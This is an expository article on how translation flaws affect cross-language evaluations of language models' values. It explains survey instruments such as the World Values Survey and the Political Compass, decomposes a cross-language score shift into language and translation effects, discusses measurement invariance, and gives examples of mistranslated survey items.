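# Translation artifacts in cross-lingual evaluations of language model values

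## Value questionnaires for language models and how they are translated

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Besides factual questions, people ask them contested ones, such as whether abortion is acceptable or how much a state should redistribute, and researchers want to know which views the answers tend to favour. They usually use a method from social science, giving the model a questionnaire that survey researchers wrote for people and scoring the replies. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists 25 studies of this kind.

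Much of the early work used English only. Later studies put the same questions to one model in several languages and compare the answers. Most use an original text in one language and translations in the others. If the answers in two languages differ, the model may respond differently to the two languages, or the two texts may differ in meaning. An *instrument* is the full set of questions or dilemmas, together with the instructions, answer options and scoring rule, and an *item* is one question or statement in it. Translators turn a *source version* into a *target version*. A *cross-language shift* is the difference between one model's scores on the same instrument in two languages. A *translation artifact* is any part of a shift, or of the absence of a shift, that is due to the translation.

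### The main instruments

The World Values Survey is an international research project that has interviewed people about work, family, religion and politics since 1981, in waves about five years apart. Nine of the 25 studies in Libovický's list use it. It already has answers from more than 1,000 people in each country, so researchers can check whose opinions a model's answers resemble. Some of its questions don't suit a model, and Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, kept 144 of the 259 questions from the seventh wave (2017–2022). The dropped questions included some about the respondent's past twelve months and some with a gap that each country fills in differently.

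The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which the psychologist Jesse Graham and colleagues published in 2011, deals specifically with moral judgement. Respondents rate how much considerations such as whether someone suffered, or whether someone showed disrespect for authority, matter when they decide what is right or wrong. They also rate how much they agree with a set of moral statements. Their answers give a separate score for each of several "foundations", such as care, fairness and loyalty.

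The Political Compass is an online test with 62 statements, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) follows a scoring scheme in which 18 statements count towards an economic axis (left to right), 43 towards a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian), and one towards neither.

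Moral vignettes are short stories or dilemmas that the model judges. Each of the Moral Foundations Vignettes describes a person breaking a moral norm, and the respondent rates how wrong the act is. In the Moral Machine experiment, a self-driving car cannot avoid killing someone, and the respondent chooses who survives. A translator has more to decide with a vignette than with a one-line statement, because the characters, the setting and the act all have to be put into the other language.

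### One item, from prompt to score

One item in the World Values Survey is the statement "Work should always come first, even if it means less spare time." Libovický's English prompt begins with an instruction to rate how far one can agree with the statement. It then gives the answer scale, where 1 means strong agreement, 3 is neutral and 5 means strong disagreement, followed by an instruction to answer with only a number, and finally the statement.

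Suppose the digit is 2. Libovický rescales all answers to run from 0 to 1, which on a five-point scale means subtracting 1 and dividing by 4, so the 2 becomes 0.25. If the average German answer were 0.40 (an invented figure), the gap would be 0.15 and its square 0.0225. The mean of these squares over all the questions gives the distance between the model and the German public. If the same model answers 3 to the German version of the item, the rescaled answer is 0.50, a cross-language shift of a quarter of the scale on this item.

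The Political Compass works without a human population. Each answer to a statement carries fixed weights, and the researcher adds them up and converts the sums into a position on the two axes:

economic position = (sum of economic weights) / 8 + 0.38

social position = (sum of social weights) / 19.5 + 2.41

With only 18 statements on the economic axis, a few changed answers can move a model visibly.

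Unlike the fixed weights, comparison with human data requires that the public and the model answered the same question, and often they did not. Libovický made some items less personal, for example by replacing "your life" with "human life", to make models less likely to refuse. This is a sensible precaution, but the human averages still come from answers to the original wording.

Models' answers also vary from one run to the next. Levy Yeyati and colleagues therefore give each model every statement four times, each time in a fresh conversation, and average the results. Libovický, who runs the whole questionnaire as a single conversation, recommends at least 100 samples for a stable estimate.

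### Where translation enters

Libovický translated the English prompts into German and Czech with Google Translate, and native speakers corrected the output, with the official World Values Survey versions for reference. The German statement about work stays very close to the English, but the text around it differs more across the languages. The English scale ends in "strongly disagree", the German in "überhaupt keine Zustimmung" (no agreement at all), and the Czech in "naprostý nesouhlas" (utter disagreement). The German prompt addresses the model with the polite *Sie*, while the Czech one uses the familiar imperative. The German instruction to give a number also reads "von 1 und 5" (literally "of 1 and 5") instead of "von 1 bis 5", an error the native speakers missed. These differences may not change any answers, but a check of the statement alone would miss them.

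Other prompts have more parts. Liu and colleagues ask the model for the percentage of people who would choose each option, and they include five worked examples to fix the format. They could use the official World Values Survey versions of the questions and examples, but the survey has no instruction to reply with a dictionary of percentages. GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, translated that instruction, and the researchers checked it by hand. The model under test therefore receives a prompt translated partly by survey professionals and partly by another language model.

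Language can also matter after the model has answered, because free-text replies, unlike digits, need interpretation. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, prompt models in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese to imagine a survey of ten random people on some topic and write out the replies. Then gpt-3.5-turbo labels each reply as for or against, and the share in favour is the score. If gpt-3.5-turbo labels Danish replies less accurately than English ones, the Danish scores may be skewed even when the questions are translated correctly. Some researchers translate the replies into English before scoring them, which adds another translation step.

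### Who makes the target version

An *official translation* is one that the instrument's owners publish or that a human survey has used. The World Values Survey has them in more than 50 languages, and the Political Compass has its own. Their advantage is that real respondents have read them, though they can still contain errors. When no suitable official version exists, a research team can hire professional translators, who can ask what an item is meant to measure before they choose a word, but this is slow and expensive.

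Machine translation with a dedicated system such as Google Translate or DeepL costs next to nothing, but its output can be far from the official wording. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues translated the English Political Compass into Spanish with DeepL, 55 of the 62 statements differed from the official Spanish version. More recently, researchers have used general language models as translators, often with a human check afterwards. This can give one model an odd mix of roles. In the experiment by Rystrøm and colleagues, gpt-3.5-turbo translated the prompts, was one of the models tested, and labelled all the answers.

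A *native-authored instrument* was written in the language in which respondents read it, so it has no source version in another language. For example, German voting advice websites match voters with parties using statements written in German. If a researcher puts those statements to a model in English, the English text is the translation. Most of the instruments above were instead written in English, so comparing English with Spanish results compares an original with a translation, while comparing Spanish with French results compares two translations.

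These categories can overlap. Libovický's German prompts were machine-translated and then corrected by native speakers who consulted official translations, so neither "machine-translated" nor "human-checked" alone would fully describe them.

### How the World Values Survey produces its language versions

For its seventh wave, the World Values Survey supplied a master questionnaire in English, Arabic, Russian and Spanish. Each national team had to provide a version in every language spoken by at least 15% of the population. The survey's secretariat and data archive monitored the work, and each translation had to pass several stages of validation before interviews could begin.

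Liu and colleagues note that if a country took part in an earlier wave, its questionnaire keeps the earlier wording for every repeated item. This is meant to ensure that a change in answers between, say, 2006 and 2018 reflects a change in opinion rather than in wording. The European Values Study, the sister survey from which the World Values Survey grew, has a similar rule. Its guide, *The TRAPD method for survey translation*, sets out five steps for a new question. Two or more translators draft independently, then settle on one text with a reviewer. An adjudicator compares that text with the master questionnaire, many countries test it on a small sample, and the team documents the whole process. Repeated questions skip the drafting and go straight to review.

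Survey researchers who keep old wording for continuity may keep a translation that is not the closest to the source. The University of Michigan's *Appendix E (Changes in Existing Translations)*, part of its guidelines for cross-national surveys, states that researchers generally keep existing translations for continuity, but that each translation must also be equivalent to the source and measure what the researchers intend. For someone who studies one country over thirty years, continuity probably matters more. A researcher who compares a language model's answers in nine languages at one point in time doesn't need continuity, but still has to work with any awkward phrase that a national team kept so as not to break its series.

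Most interviews take place face to face, so the wording of these texts has to work when read aloud. The translations are also organized more by country than by language. The seventh wave has data from twelve Spanish-speaking countries, each with its own team, so there may be several Spanish texts. In Singapore, respondents may see the questionnaire in more than one language, in which case the national results combine answers to different language versions. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues restricted their language experiment to ten countries where the survey used a single language.

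### Why researchers compare languages

Accountability is one reason to test models in several languages. A company sells the same chatbot to English, Spanish and French speakers, and, as Levy Yeyati and colleagues argue, none of these groups can see the answers the others receive. Audits of political bias have mostly used English, and an English audit will not reveal whether a model leans differently in Spanish.

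Another reason is an interest in culture. Users seldom tell a chatbot their nationality, so Rystrøm and colleagues treat a Danish prompt as if it came from a Dane and test whether the answers resemble Danish or American opinion. Studies disagree on whether the language of a prompt moves a model's answers toward the opinions of that language's speakers. Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Durmus and colleagues in which translating the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish did not have this effect. In Liu and colleagues' own experiment, switching to the local language improved the match in over 82% of 240 comparisons. The two studies used different models and different methods of extracting opinions from them, so the disagreement may have little to do with the language of the prompt.

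Machine translation seems to have become common in this work largely because of the number of languages. A 2025 study by Helwe and colleagues, which Levy Yeyati and colleagues describe, gave the Political Compass test to fifteen models in 33 languages. Software can easily translate the roughly 2,000 statements this involves, which would be a large job for human translators. Researchers cannot always use official translations instead, because these do not exist for every language and no longer match the questionnaire once a researcher rewords an item or adds an instruction meant only for models.

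Levy Yeyati and colleagues used the official versions for their main comparison and still found large shifts. On the economic axis, where lower numbers are further left, the older model GPT-3.5 scored −5.65 in English and −0.87 in French. GPT-5.2 moved the other way on the same French text, from −5.71 to −7.43. The text therefore cannot be the whole explanation, but it could be part of it, because two models may react in opposite ways to one badly chosen phrase. As Levy Yeyati and colleagues point out, with a single version per language, the language and the version change together, so a researcher cannot tell from the scores alone whether a difference comes from the model's response to French or from the way the 62 sentences were translated.

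## What makes a difference between languages a translation artifact

Calling part of a score difference between languages a translation artifact means claiming that the model would have scored differently on a better translation of the same questions.

The term "translation artifact" has an older use in tests with right and wrong answers. *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe and colleagues, 2020) used it for unintended effects of translation on test results. *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026) describes an example from tests where a model judges how two sentences relate. Translators had translated the two sentences separately, so the pairs shared fewer words than in English, which gave models a clue unrelated to meaning. Tests of values have no right answers, and artifacts in them are measured in points of the score.

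### The parts of a shift

Take an English statement and a Spanish version that is weaker, for instance because "must" has become "should". Four texts matter here, and each letter also stands for the model's average score on that text over many runs:

- A: the English original
- B: an English statement weakened in the same way
- C: a Spanish statement as strong as the original
- D: the weaker Spanish statement, which the model actually receives

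The difference between D and A splits up like this:

D − A = (C − A) + (B − A) + (D − C − B + A)

C − A is the language effect, the change in score when the language changes and the content stays the same. B − A is the translation effect, the change in score when the content changes and the language stays the same. The last bracket is the interaction, which is zero if weakening the statement has the same effect in Spanish as in English. Any actual measurement also contains noise:

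measured shift = language effect + translation effect + interaction + run-to-run noise

With invented scores of A = 3.0, B = 3.3, C = 3.2 and D = 3.6, the shift is 0.6, which consists of a language effect of 0.2, a translation effect of 0.3 and an interaction of 0.1. The artifact is D − C, or 0.4, because using the faithful Spanish statement instead would reduce the shift by that much. The artifact includes the interaction because the interaction would not arise without the flaw.

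Most studies only have scores for A and D, as in Levy Yeyati and colleagues' main comparison. What a researcher can estimate depends on which of the four texts the model answers:

| Texts the model answers, over many runs | What the researcher can estimate |
|---|---|
| A and D | Noise, and the sum of the other terms |
| A, C and D | Language effect; translation effect and interaction together |
| A, B and D | Translation effect; language effect and interaction together |
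| A, B, C and D | Every term |

Repeating an evaluation only addresses noise. In Levy Yeyati and colleagues' main comparison, the standard deviation of a shift across four runs was never above 1.09 points, so noise can hardly explain GPT-3.5's economic shift of 4.78 points between English and French. But more runs with the same two texts would only measure D − A more precisely, and D − A includes the effect of any mistranslation. Levy Yeyati and colleagues do not claim that their DeepL translations separate the language effect from the translation effect. Each translation is another D with its own unknown flaws, run in a separate session.

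Some researchers assume that translation has no effect. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) compares models' answers to multiple-choice questions across languages and assumes that each question is equally difficult in every language, so it counts any remaining difference in correct answers as a difference in the model's ability. This is reasonable if the translations are good, but it leaves the effect of translation unmeasured.

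### Measurement invariance

Survey researchers had this problem long before language models. They ask for *measurement invariance*, the condition that an instrument relates to what it measures in the same way in every language or group. *Position* (2025) gives Meredith's formal definition, under which people with the same underlying value must have the same distribution of answers, whatever their group. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) points out that groups can still score differently when invariance holds. For example, Germans and Americans could differ sharply over immigration on an invariant questionnaire.

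The usual model of a single answer is linear:

answer = intercept + loading × value + error

The value is the respondent's position on whatever the instrument measures, such as support for immigration. Researchers can't observe it directly. The intercept is the average answer of someone whose value is zero, and the loading is how much the answer rises when the value rises by one. The error covers everything else that affects the answer.

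A translation can change an item's intercept or its loading. One of Leitgöb and colleagues' example items asks whether immigrants should be encouraged to come to the country. If a translator writes "allowed" instead of "encouraged", people at every level of support for immigration will agree more readily, which raises the intercept. If the translator picks a phrase so vague that supporters and opponents of immigration answer it alike, the loading falls towards zero.

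A lower loading can also shift respondents' answers in opposite directions. If the loading drops from 1 to 0.5, someone with a value of +2 answers one point lower, and someone with a value of −2 answers one point higher.

Researchers test for invariance in steps, and each step allows more comparisons:

- *Configural* invariance: the same items measure the same value in every group. This does not yet allow any comparison of scores.
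- *Metric* invariance: the loadings are also equal. Researchers can then compare relationships, for example how strongly support for immigration varies with age.
- *Scalar* invariance: the intercepts are equal too. Only now can researchers compare averages.

When full invariance fails, many researchers accept a partial form in which at least two items per value have equal loadings and intercepts across groups. *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* (2017) states that partial scalar invariance can be enough to compare model-estimated averages of the underlying value, but that comparing observed averages requires full scalar invariance. Political Compass scores are observed scores, calculated as sums of weighted answers, so comparing them across languages also requires full scalar invariance.

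To run the test, researchers fit the linear model to both groups, first with free loadings and intercepts, then with equal loadings, then with equal intercepts as well. They usually accept each added constraint if a fit index called CFI drops by no more than about 0.01. *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (2026) reports such a test for English and Chinese versions of a questionnaire about how empathetic people find a technology. CFI fell from 0.974 to 0.971 to 0.964, so the Chinese translation passed every level.

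Values questionnaires often do worse. *How Harmful are Survey Translations?* (Davidov and De Beuckelaer, 2010) used European survey data to test 21 items on basic human values, such as tradition and self-direction, across pairs of countries or language regions. At least one value failed partial scalar invariance in 22 of the 30 pairs that had answered in different languages (73%) and in 8 of the 16 pairs that shared a language (50%).

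The gap suggests that translation does some damage even under the European Social Survey's careful procedures, though the gap is a rough figure from few pairs. But the 50% shows that a failed invariance test does not prove a translation artifact, since invariance often failed even when the language was the same. Leitgöb and colleagues list other possible causes, such as ambiguous source items and questions that do not apply in some cultures. Davidov and De Beuckelaer say that they could not fully separate language from culture.

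### Created and hidden differences

Both examples below are invented. A questionnaire has ten statements about obedience to authority, with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In English, a model answers 2 to "Citizens must obey every law" and 3 to the other nine, for an average of 2.9. The Spanish translations of those nine are faithful, and the model again answers 3 to each. But the Spanish version of the remaining statement says that citizens should generally obey the law, and the model answers 4, so the Spanish average is 3.1.

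The model's value has not changed, but the intercept of the tenth item has gone up by 2, which shifts the mean of the ten items by 0.2. If the model gives the same digits on every run, there is no noise and the result looks very reliable. Leaving out the tenth item reduces the shift to zero.

It helps to check how many items a shift depends on. In Levy Yeyati and colleagues' comparison of Spanish with English, five statements account for 57% of the total movement on the economic axis, counting movement in either direction. Researchers can look for mistranslations in those five first, but the shift could also be concentrated there because the model responds differently to Spanish on just a few topics.

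In the other example, the model really is less deferential in Spanish, and with faithful translations every answer would be 0.3 lower on average. But three of the ten translations are too weak, and each raises its answer by one point. Seven items then fall by 0.3 and three rise by 0.7, so the average doesn't change. The researcher reports that the model answers similarly in both languages, when in fact an artifact of +0.3 has canceled a real shift of −0.3.

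Leitgöb and colleagues give a formula that separates such changes in a human survey:

change in average answer = change in intercept + change in loading × new value + old loading × change in value

With every loading equal to 1, averaging over the ten items gives 0.3 + 0 − 0.3 = 0. The formula was made for surveys repeated over time. Separate groups have no natural "old" and "new", so the split depends on which group the researcher takes as the baseline. For a translated questionnaire, the source version is the obvious baseline.

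Looking at the items one by one would expose the hidden shift in this example, because scores on the seven faithfully translated items all fall. It would not help if the artifact were spread evenly, for instance if the Spanish answer options made agreement slightly easier on every item, because every item would then show a change of zero. Even an invariance test with thousands of human respondents would not detect this artifact if the loadings were equal, since a uniform rise in all intercepts looks the same as a rise in the value.

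### What carries over from people to models

A statement that is easier to agree with will also tend to get more agreement from a model, which will shift the average.

The invariance test mostly does not work for a study of one model, because it needs many respondents with different values and the model is only one respondent. Running the model a hundred times gives a hundred answers from the same value, so the spread between them is error and cannot be used to estimate the loading. If the model's answer is higher in Spanish, either the intercept or the value may have changed, and its answers to that item are not enough to tell which. Levy Yeyati and colleagues accordingly state that they do not carry out a full invariance test.

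Treating the intercept and loading as properties of the text also creates a problem. Under the linear model, respondents with the same value should then react to a translation in the same way on average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same score on the economic axis in English, but their scores shifted in opposite directions in French. If the axis measures a single value, a translation flaw alone can't explain both shifts with one set of French intercepts and loadings. Either the models' values changed differently with the language, or each model has its own intercepts and loadings.

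Many models can serve as the population. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) treated 102 models as respondents to 250 maths problems in 11 languages. In such tests, an item's difficulty corresponds to the intercept, and its discrimination (how sharply it separates strong from weak models) corresponds to the loading. They measured how similar the item rankings were across languages, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (identical rankings). Agreement was 0.53 for difficulty and only 0.19 for discrimination.

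Dhar and colleagues also found that translation made specific items harder or easier, beyond any general difference between the languages. This is direct evidence against the assumption in *The Masked Advantage*, at least for these tests. To find such items, they used the quarter of items with the most stable difficulty ranks as a common reference. A flaw that affected all items equally would affect the reference items too, so it would look like a difference in ability.

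This approach is harder to use for values because it is unclear whether models' answers reflect values at all. According to *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), the data within each group must fit the questionnaire's intended structure before groups of models can be compared with each other or with people. No language model's data fitted any model of human personality, so these comparisons could not be made.

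*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values, cites a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models on 29 psychological questionnaires. Many questionnaires include statements worded in opposite directions, and people who agree with one kind tend to disagree with the other (correlations of −0.69 to −0.82). Models that agreed more with one kind also agreed more with the other (correlations of 0.61 to 0.81). Response bias, such as a general tendency to agree, accounted for 81–90% of the variance in models' answers and 9–16% in people's. A questionnaire could therefore pass an invariance test across languages just because models agree equally often in all of them.

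Researchers can also have a model simulate a population of respondents. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) did this and found metric invariance between simulated men and women, but only limited support for scalar invariance. A researcher could test two translations the same way, though the result would describe the simulated people, not the answers the model gives without a persona.

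Survey researchers also disagree about how strictly to require invariance. *GYROval* uses an index of "emancipative values" whose creator, Christian Welzel, rejects strict invariance as a requirement. Sokolov found that the index, except for one part, fails invariance across countries. If people's answers don't meet that standard, it would be odd to expect a model's answers to the same items to meet it.

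### Other reasons for a shift

A model may not understand a language well. It might misread a faithfully translated Swahili statement and choose the middle option. A better translation would not change this, so it is part of the language effect, although it is not evidence about the model's values. In Dhar and colleagues' maths problems, the difficulty rankings for German and Russian correlate at 0.72, and those for French and Swahili at 0.29. Either the models' poor understanding of Swahili or poorly written Swahili in the test could produce such a low correlation.

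Researchers can tell a translation artifact from a real difference between languages only by examining the test items. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) describes a study by Plaza Ortiz and colleagues, who checked the Spanish translation of a knowledge test item by item. They traced a significant share of the models' errors to translation faults, such as ambiguous answer choices and mistranslated technical terms. A values item has no wrong answer that would suggest a faulty translation, but a researcher can ask the model, in the target language, to explain what the statement means.

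Models are also sensitive to rewording within one language. Levy Yeyati and colleagues paraphrased the 62 English statements by translating them into German and back with DeepL, which changed 53 of them. The economic score moved by 0.9 to 2.5 points for four of the five models. GPT-5.2's shift between English and French, at 1.7 points, falls within that range.

All four models moved to the right, so the round-trip translation may have changed some meanings as well as the wording, and the paraphrases ran in separate sessions. But every translation involves choices between equally good phrasings, and a model may react to those choices in ways a translator could not foresee. This is best treated as a second kind of noise, which can be reduced by testing more versions of the wording but not by running the same version more times. A difference no bigger than the scatter across good English paraphrases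 is equally weak evidence of an artifact and of a response to the language.

A real response to the language is the difference that remains after other causes are ruled out. Levy Yeyati and colleagues mention that it may come from differences between languages in the training data's volume, framing of issues and vocabulary for institutions, or in the supervision models receive after training. Such a response should appear with any adequate translation, in a model that can explain the items correctly.

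### A word with no equivalent

The definition is harder to apply when the target language has no word with the same connotation. Leitgöb and colleagues describe a survey question on the importance of civil disobedience. When researchers asked people in six countries about it, those in Canada and the United States associated the term with violence, while those in Denmark, Germany, Hungary and Spain did not. Suppose a model approves of civil disobedience more strongly in German than in English, and the German text uses the standard term. The German term's milder connotation could be a translation artifact or part of the language.

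A difference between languages is a translation artifact if a better translation would have avoided it. According to Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016), a good survey translation keeps the meaning and question format similar, retains the measurement properties, including the range of answers, and presents respondents with the same stimulus. If some German text meets these criteria and also suggests violence as the English does, the difference is an artifact of the version used. If every adequate German text has the milder connotation, the difference is part of the language effect.

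In practice the requirements conflict. A translator could spell out that the protest may turn violent, which restores the connotation but replaces a short term with a clause and makes explicit what the English only suggests. Some researchers will accept that translation and call the standard term an artifact, and others will not. The choice should probably depend on the study's purpose. The standard term is right for studying what German users get from a chatbot, because they will type that term. A study comparing a model's attitude to violent protest across languages would do better to describe the act in plain words in both languages.

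Connotations can differ even among speakers of the same language. Leitgöb and colleagues also report that, when asked about pride in their country's social security system, many Mexicans took the question to be about safety from crime and violence, while Spaniards thought mainly of health benefits. A Mexican survey team can look for a clearer phrase, but a model prompted in Spanish has no nationality, and its reading may depend on whose Spanish it mostly learned from.

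The English original isn't neutral either. Artetxe and colleagues remark that one could equally say the original datasets contain the artifacts and translation only changes or even reduces them. In the civil disobedience example, people thought of violence in only two of the six countries.

### Comparing without a perfect translation

A more general objection is that Text C, the Spanish statement exactly as strong as the English one, is an ideal that people can check only by judgement. Two good translators will write different versions of it, and the model may score differently on each. The language effect then has no single value, and the artifact is defined relative to a text that does not exist. Levy Yeyati and colleagues come close to this view when they decline to read their results as a pure effect of language.

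The best way to separate a language effect from a translation artifact without needing a perfect translation is to use many texts. A researcher comparing Spanish with English can define the language effect as the average score over all adequate Spanish versions minus the average over all adequate English wordings. The artifact in one Spanish version is the difference between its score, averaged over enough runs to rule out noise, and the Spanish average. If scores on single versions have a standard deviation of 0.4 (an invented figure), the average of 16 independent versions has a standard error of 0.1.

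*Apples to Apples?* (2026), which studies how well models predict text in different languages, shows why one translation is not enough. On some of the measures it examines, using a different German translation of the same material changes how German ranks against English.

Averaging several translations removes only the errors that differ between them. Tsai, Lechner and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Translator Backgrounds and Machine Translation*, had 32 people translate an English questionnaire into German, some from scratch and some by correcting machine output, and gave each version to about 250 respondents. The versions based on machine output were more alike and closer to the official translation. But when translators overlooked a machine error, it biased the results systematically, and averaging versions that share an error does not remove it. Close agreement between translations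 is reassuring only if they were made independently.

Someone also has to decide which versions count as adequate, so the reply doesn't settle the case of civil disobedience. And all the Spanish versions are translated from one English questionnaire, so they may share traces of English that text originally written in Spanish would not have. The average therefore measures the model's response to Spanish translated from English, which may differ from its response to the Spanish that people write for themselves.

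## Items whose meaning or connotation changes in translation

A translated item can read well and still ask something different from the original. The University of Michigan's *Appendix C (Examples of Common Causes of Mistranslation)* collects real cases from the translation guidelines of the European Social Survey, which compares attitudes across Europe every two years. For *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024), Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues asked native speakers to compare the English World Values Survey with the version in their own language. The speakers flagged significant discrepancies, such as a more leading question or stronger language, rather than looking for word-for-word matches.

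### How an item can change

The simplest error is a word with the wrong sense. One team in the European Social Survey translated "wealthy" as "healthy", and other countries copied the mistake when teams that shared a language consulted each other. If an item asks how important it is to be wealthy, a model will probably rate the mistranslated version higher and so look more materialistic in that language. Other mistranslations could lower the score, depending on which of the two things the model rates higher.

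A native speaker found that the Hausa World Values Survey uses *ta'addanci* ("terrorism") where the English has "crime". The word is related to the correct one but much stronger. A model will probably agree less readily that immigrants bring terrorism than that they bring crime, but if the item asks how serious the problem is, the stronger word should raise the model's rating. Weaker words have the opposite effect, so an act seems more justifiable when the item uses a milder word for it.

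Translators also leave out qualifiers. Dropping "in most cases" makes a statement absolute and harder to agree with, while dropping "always" makes it easier to agree with. The Mandarin World Values Survey has two such omissions. Item 38 in English states that adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents. The Mandarin omits "long-term care", which probably makes the duty lighter and agreement more likely. Item 189 asks whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. The Mandarin omits "for a man", which should hardly matter because "wife" already implies it.

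Machine translation may be especially prone to losing words that express degrees of certainty, such as "probably". Comstock, Sharma and Belov (2025), in *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation*, found that machine translation, unlike human translation, narrows the range of meanings in a text, particularly among words about knowledge and certainty. They did not study questionnaires, where a single word of this kind can determine the answer.

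An added presupposition can make a statement hard to reject. One item in the English survey is "When a mother works for pay, the children suffer". In the Vietnamese version, the children suffer when a mother spends too much time working. "Too much" already suggests harm, so even someone who sees nothing wrong with mothers having jobs may agree. Researchers usually treat agreement as a sign of traditional gender views, so a model will look more traditional in Vietnamese than in English.

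The Vietnamese item also drops "for pay", which widens its scope to unpaid work, for example on a family farm. In Swahili, *imani* does not fully imply religion, so an item on the importance of religion may get higher ratings from people who have faith but do not practise. Narrowing an item's scope can lower a score. The European Social Survey asks whether most people can be trusted or whether "you can't be too careful in dealing with people", and one translator changed the second "people" to "strangers", which makes caution more attractive and respondents seem less trusting. Replacing "and" with "or" also changes the answers to factual questions, since more people have been unemployed or seeking work than both at once.

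The same translation may also have lost part of a negation. The guide renders the translation's second option in English as "can't be mistrustful with strangers". The original recommends caution, but this wording, taken literally, advises against it, so a trusting respondent could choose either option. If a simple statement rated from 1 to 5 loses its "not", an answer of *x* should become 6 − *x*. A 2 would become a 4, but a 3 would stay a 3, so neutral answers can hide even a complete reversal of meaning.

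Changes in connotation are harder to spot because the translation may still match the dictionary. In the European Values Study, Spain's scores on a loyalty item did not fit its other results, and the Spanish word turned out to suggest sexual faithfulness. A model that picks up this connotation would answer a question about loyalty to friends partly as a question about marriage. Its score would move towards its view of infidelity, which could raise or lower the score.

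Native speakers' notes can be wrong too. *Domashnyaya khozyayka* is an ordinary Russian term for a housewife, but the Russian speaker objected that it means something like "an owner who is at home" instead. The speaker seems to have described the phrase's parts rather than its use. Kazemi and colleagues warn that interpreters may disagree about which differences are significant.

### Details that a vignette has to settle

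Vignettes can go wrong in all these ways too, and a translation often has to specify details that English leaves open. Skórski (2026), in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, describes a Reddit post whose author asks if it was wrong to sleep with a woman to break up a couple. Claude, a language model from Anthropic, used a much coarser verb for "sleep with" when translating the post into Polish. Skórski points out the coarser tone, which makes the narrator sound callous and should lead to a harsher verdict. The Polish verb ending also marks the narrator as a man, which the English sentence does not.

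The examples in the table are invented, and the effects are what one would expect, not measured results.

| Detail | What changes | Likely effect on the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Kinship term | "Brother" becomes the Chinese word for an elder brother | Disobeying him seems worse |
| Form of address | A teenager's complaint to an old neighbour uses the familiar "you" | The complaint seems ruder and more wrong |
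| Grammatical gender | A careless "nurse" becomes a woman | Depends on whether the model judges women more harshly |
| Law | A 19-year-old buys beer, which is illegal in the United States but legal in Germany | Milder in German if the story now seems to take place in Germany |
| Money | Someone keeps a lost 100 dollars, which becomes 100 yen | Milder, because 100 yen is worth less than a dollar |

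Adapting a moral dilemma to another culture may keep the moral weight of an act the same, but it also lets the translator change facts, such as a sum of money or a character's age. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) used language models to translate moral dilemmas between English and Chinese, with instructions to adapt them culturally where appropriate. Unless someone lists the changes, a researcher can't tell whether a different verdict comes from the language or from a different story. One model translated into Chinese and another into English, because the first had become unreliable on the service the researchers used. The two models may adapt stories differently, so the changes may also depend on the direction of translation.

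### Correcting an item or keeping its human data

Kazemi and colleagues noted the discrepancies but left the questionnaires unchanged, because the human respondents had answered them as written. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo 94 questions in 21 combinations of country and language, telling the models to answer as a citizen of the country. They averaged each answer over three runs and counted it as an error if it was at least 50% above or below the human average.

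Suppose the human average on an item is 4 out of 10 and the model answers 3. The difference of 1 is below the limit of 2, so this is not an error. If a researcher then removes a leading phrase like "too much" and the model's answer drops to 2, the item becomes an error even though the translation is better. The human average still comes from the old wording. When the human average is low, even a small change in wording can have this result, since one point is enough at an average of 2.

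The flawed official wording is fairer for comparing a model with the Vietnamese public, but it introduces an artifact when comparing the model's Vietnamese and English answers. A researcher who needs both comparisons can run the flagged items twice, once with the official wording and once with a corrected version. This takes only a few extra prompts, and the difference between the two runs also gives an estimate of the artifact.

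Even with the official text, the model and the public may react differently to its flaws. The native Shona speaker reported that some questions were understandable but not quite right, with unfamiliar wording. Human respondents had an interviewer who could repeat the question, while the model had only the text. Kazemi and colleagues found an error rate more than five times higher in the languages with the fewest online resources than in those with the most, which they attribute to the models' weaker knowledge of the low-resource languages. If translations into these languages are also more awkward, some of the gap may come from the questionnaires. Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that phrasing may influence the answers but do not estimate by how much.

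### How much translation disturbs surveys of people

Davidov and De Beuckelaer's study of European value surveys gives the most direct estimate. The difference between country pairs with and without a common language is clearer among the more serious failures. At least two values failed partial scalar invariance in 10 of the 30 pairs with different languages, but in only 2 of the 16 pairs with the same language. Three or more values failed in 6 of the 30 and in none of the 16. When they tested all ten countries and regions together, the data did not support even partial scalar invariance.

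Hedonism failed most often in the pairs with different languages. One of its two items describes a man who likes to "spoil" himself (the quotation marks are in the English original). Translations of "spoil" may differ in how much disapproval they imply, though the study did not examine individual words.

The researchers tested eight pairs with a common language in each of two survey rounds, which makes the 16 pairs, and the results varied by language. English-speaking and Dutch-speaking countries passed for every value, while French-speaking and German-speaking ones almost never did. Davidov and De Beuckelaer describe an earlier study of employees at one multinational company, in which scalar invariance held across Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States but failed whenever the comparison involved more than one language. This supports the view that translation matters, but employees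 of one company are a narrow sample. The European Social Survey has since revised its values scale to use shorter, simpler items.

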